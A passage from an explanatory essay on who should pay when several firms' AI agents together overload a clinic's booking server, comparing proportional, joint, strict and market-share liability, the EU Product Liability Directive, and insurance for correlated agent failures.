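| All three were at fault and can pay | $45,000 | $27,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| All three were at fault, B is bankrupt, and each owes only its share | $45,000 | $27,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| All three were at fault, B is bankrupt, and they are jointly liable | $56,250 | $33,750 | $0 | $0 |
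| A and B are strictly liable in proportion to their requests | $0 | $54,000 | $36,000 | $0 |

Joint liability lets the clinic collect the full amount from any liable party that can pay, and the liable parties then divide the costs among themselves. In the fifth row, the host and A split B's missing $18,000 in proportion to their own shares. This protects the clinic, but a rich firm may pay for a poor one's mistakes.

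Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. The clinic doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside anyone's agent, which can be very difficult. But splitting the loss weakens each firm's reason to prevent it. Suppose B could have avoided the $90,000 loss by slowing to 30 requests per second, at a cost of $40,000. This would have saved $50,000 overall, but B would rather pay its $36,000 share of the loss. Because the server would have survived if either A or B had been absent, each could be charged the full $90,000. That would give B enough reason to slow down, but together the two firms would pay twice the loss.

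The host could have prevented the failure far more cheaply by setting one shared limit of 120. Making it pay for the combined harm would give it a strong reason to do so, and it could pass the expense on to its customers. More generally, it makes sense to place responsibility on whoever can see and control the total, which will often be the platform. But heavy liability also gives a platform another reason, or excuse, to exclude its competitors' agents.

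The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, and when several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly liable. Courts must also consider how a product might be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. But the directive compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover the clinic's lost bookings.

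Insurance could ensure the clinic is paid even if B goes bankrupt. If this failure has a 2% chance each year, the average annual loss is $1,800, so an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. It could offer a discount to hosts that set a shared limit. The estimate is much harder to make for AI agents, because the same model may run in thousands of firms and fail in all of them on the same day, leaving the insurer with thousands of claims.

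On the open internet, there may be no host that can see the total, and the clinic may not know whose agents overloaded its site. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1980, when it let a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug sue several manufacturers, although she couldn't identify which one had made it. Each could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. A similar rule could divide the clinic's loss among the companies that run agents, according to how much traffic each sends, but careful companies would then pay for careless ones.
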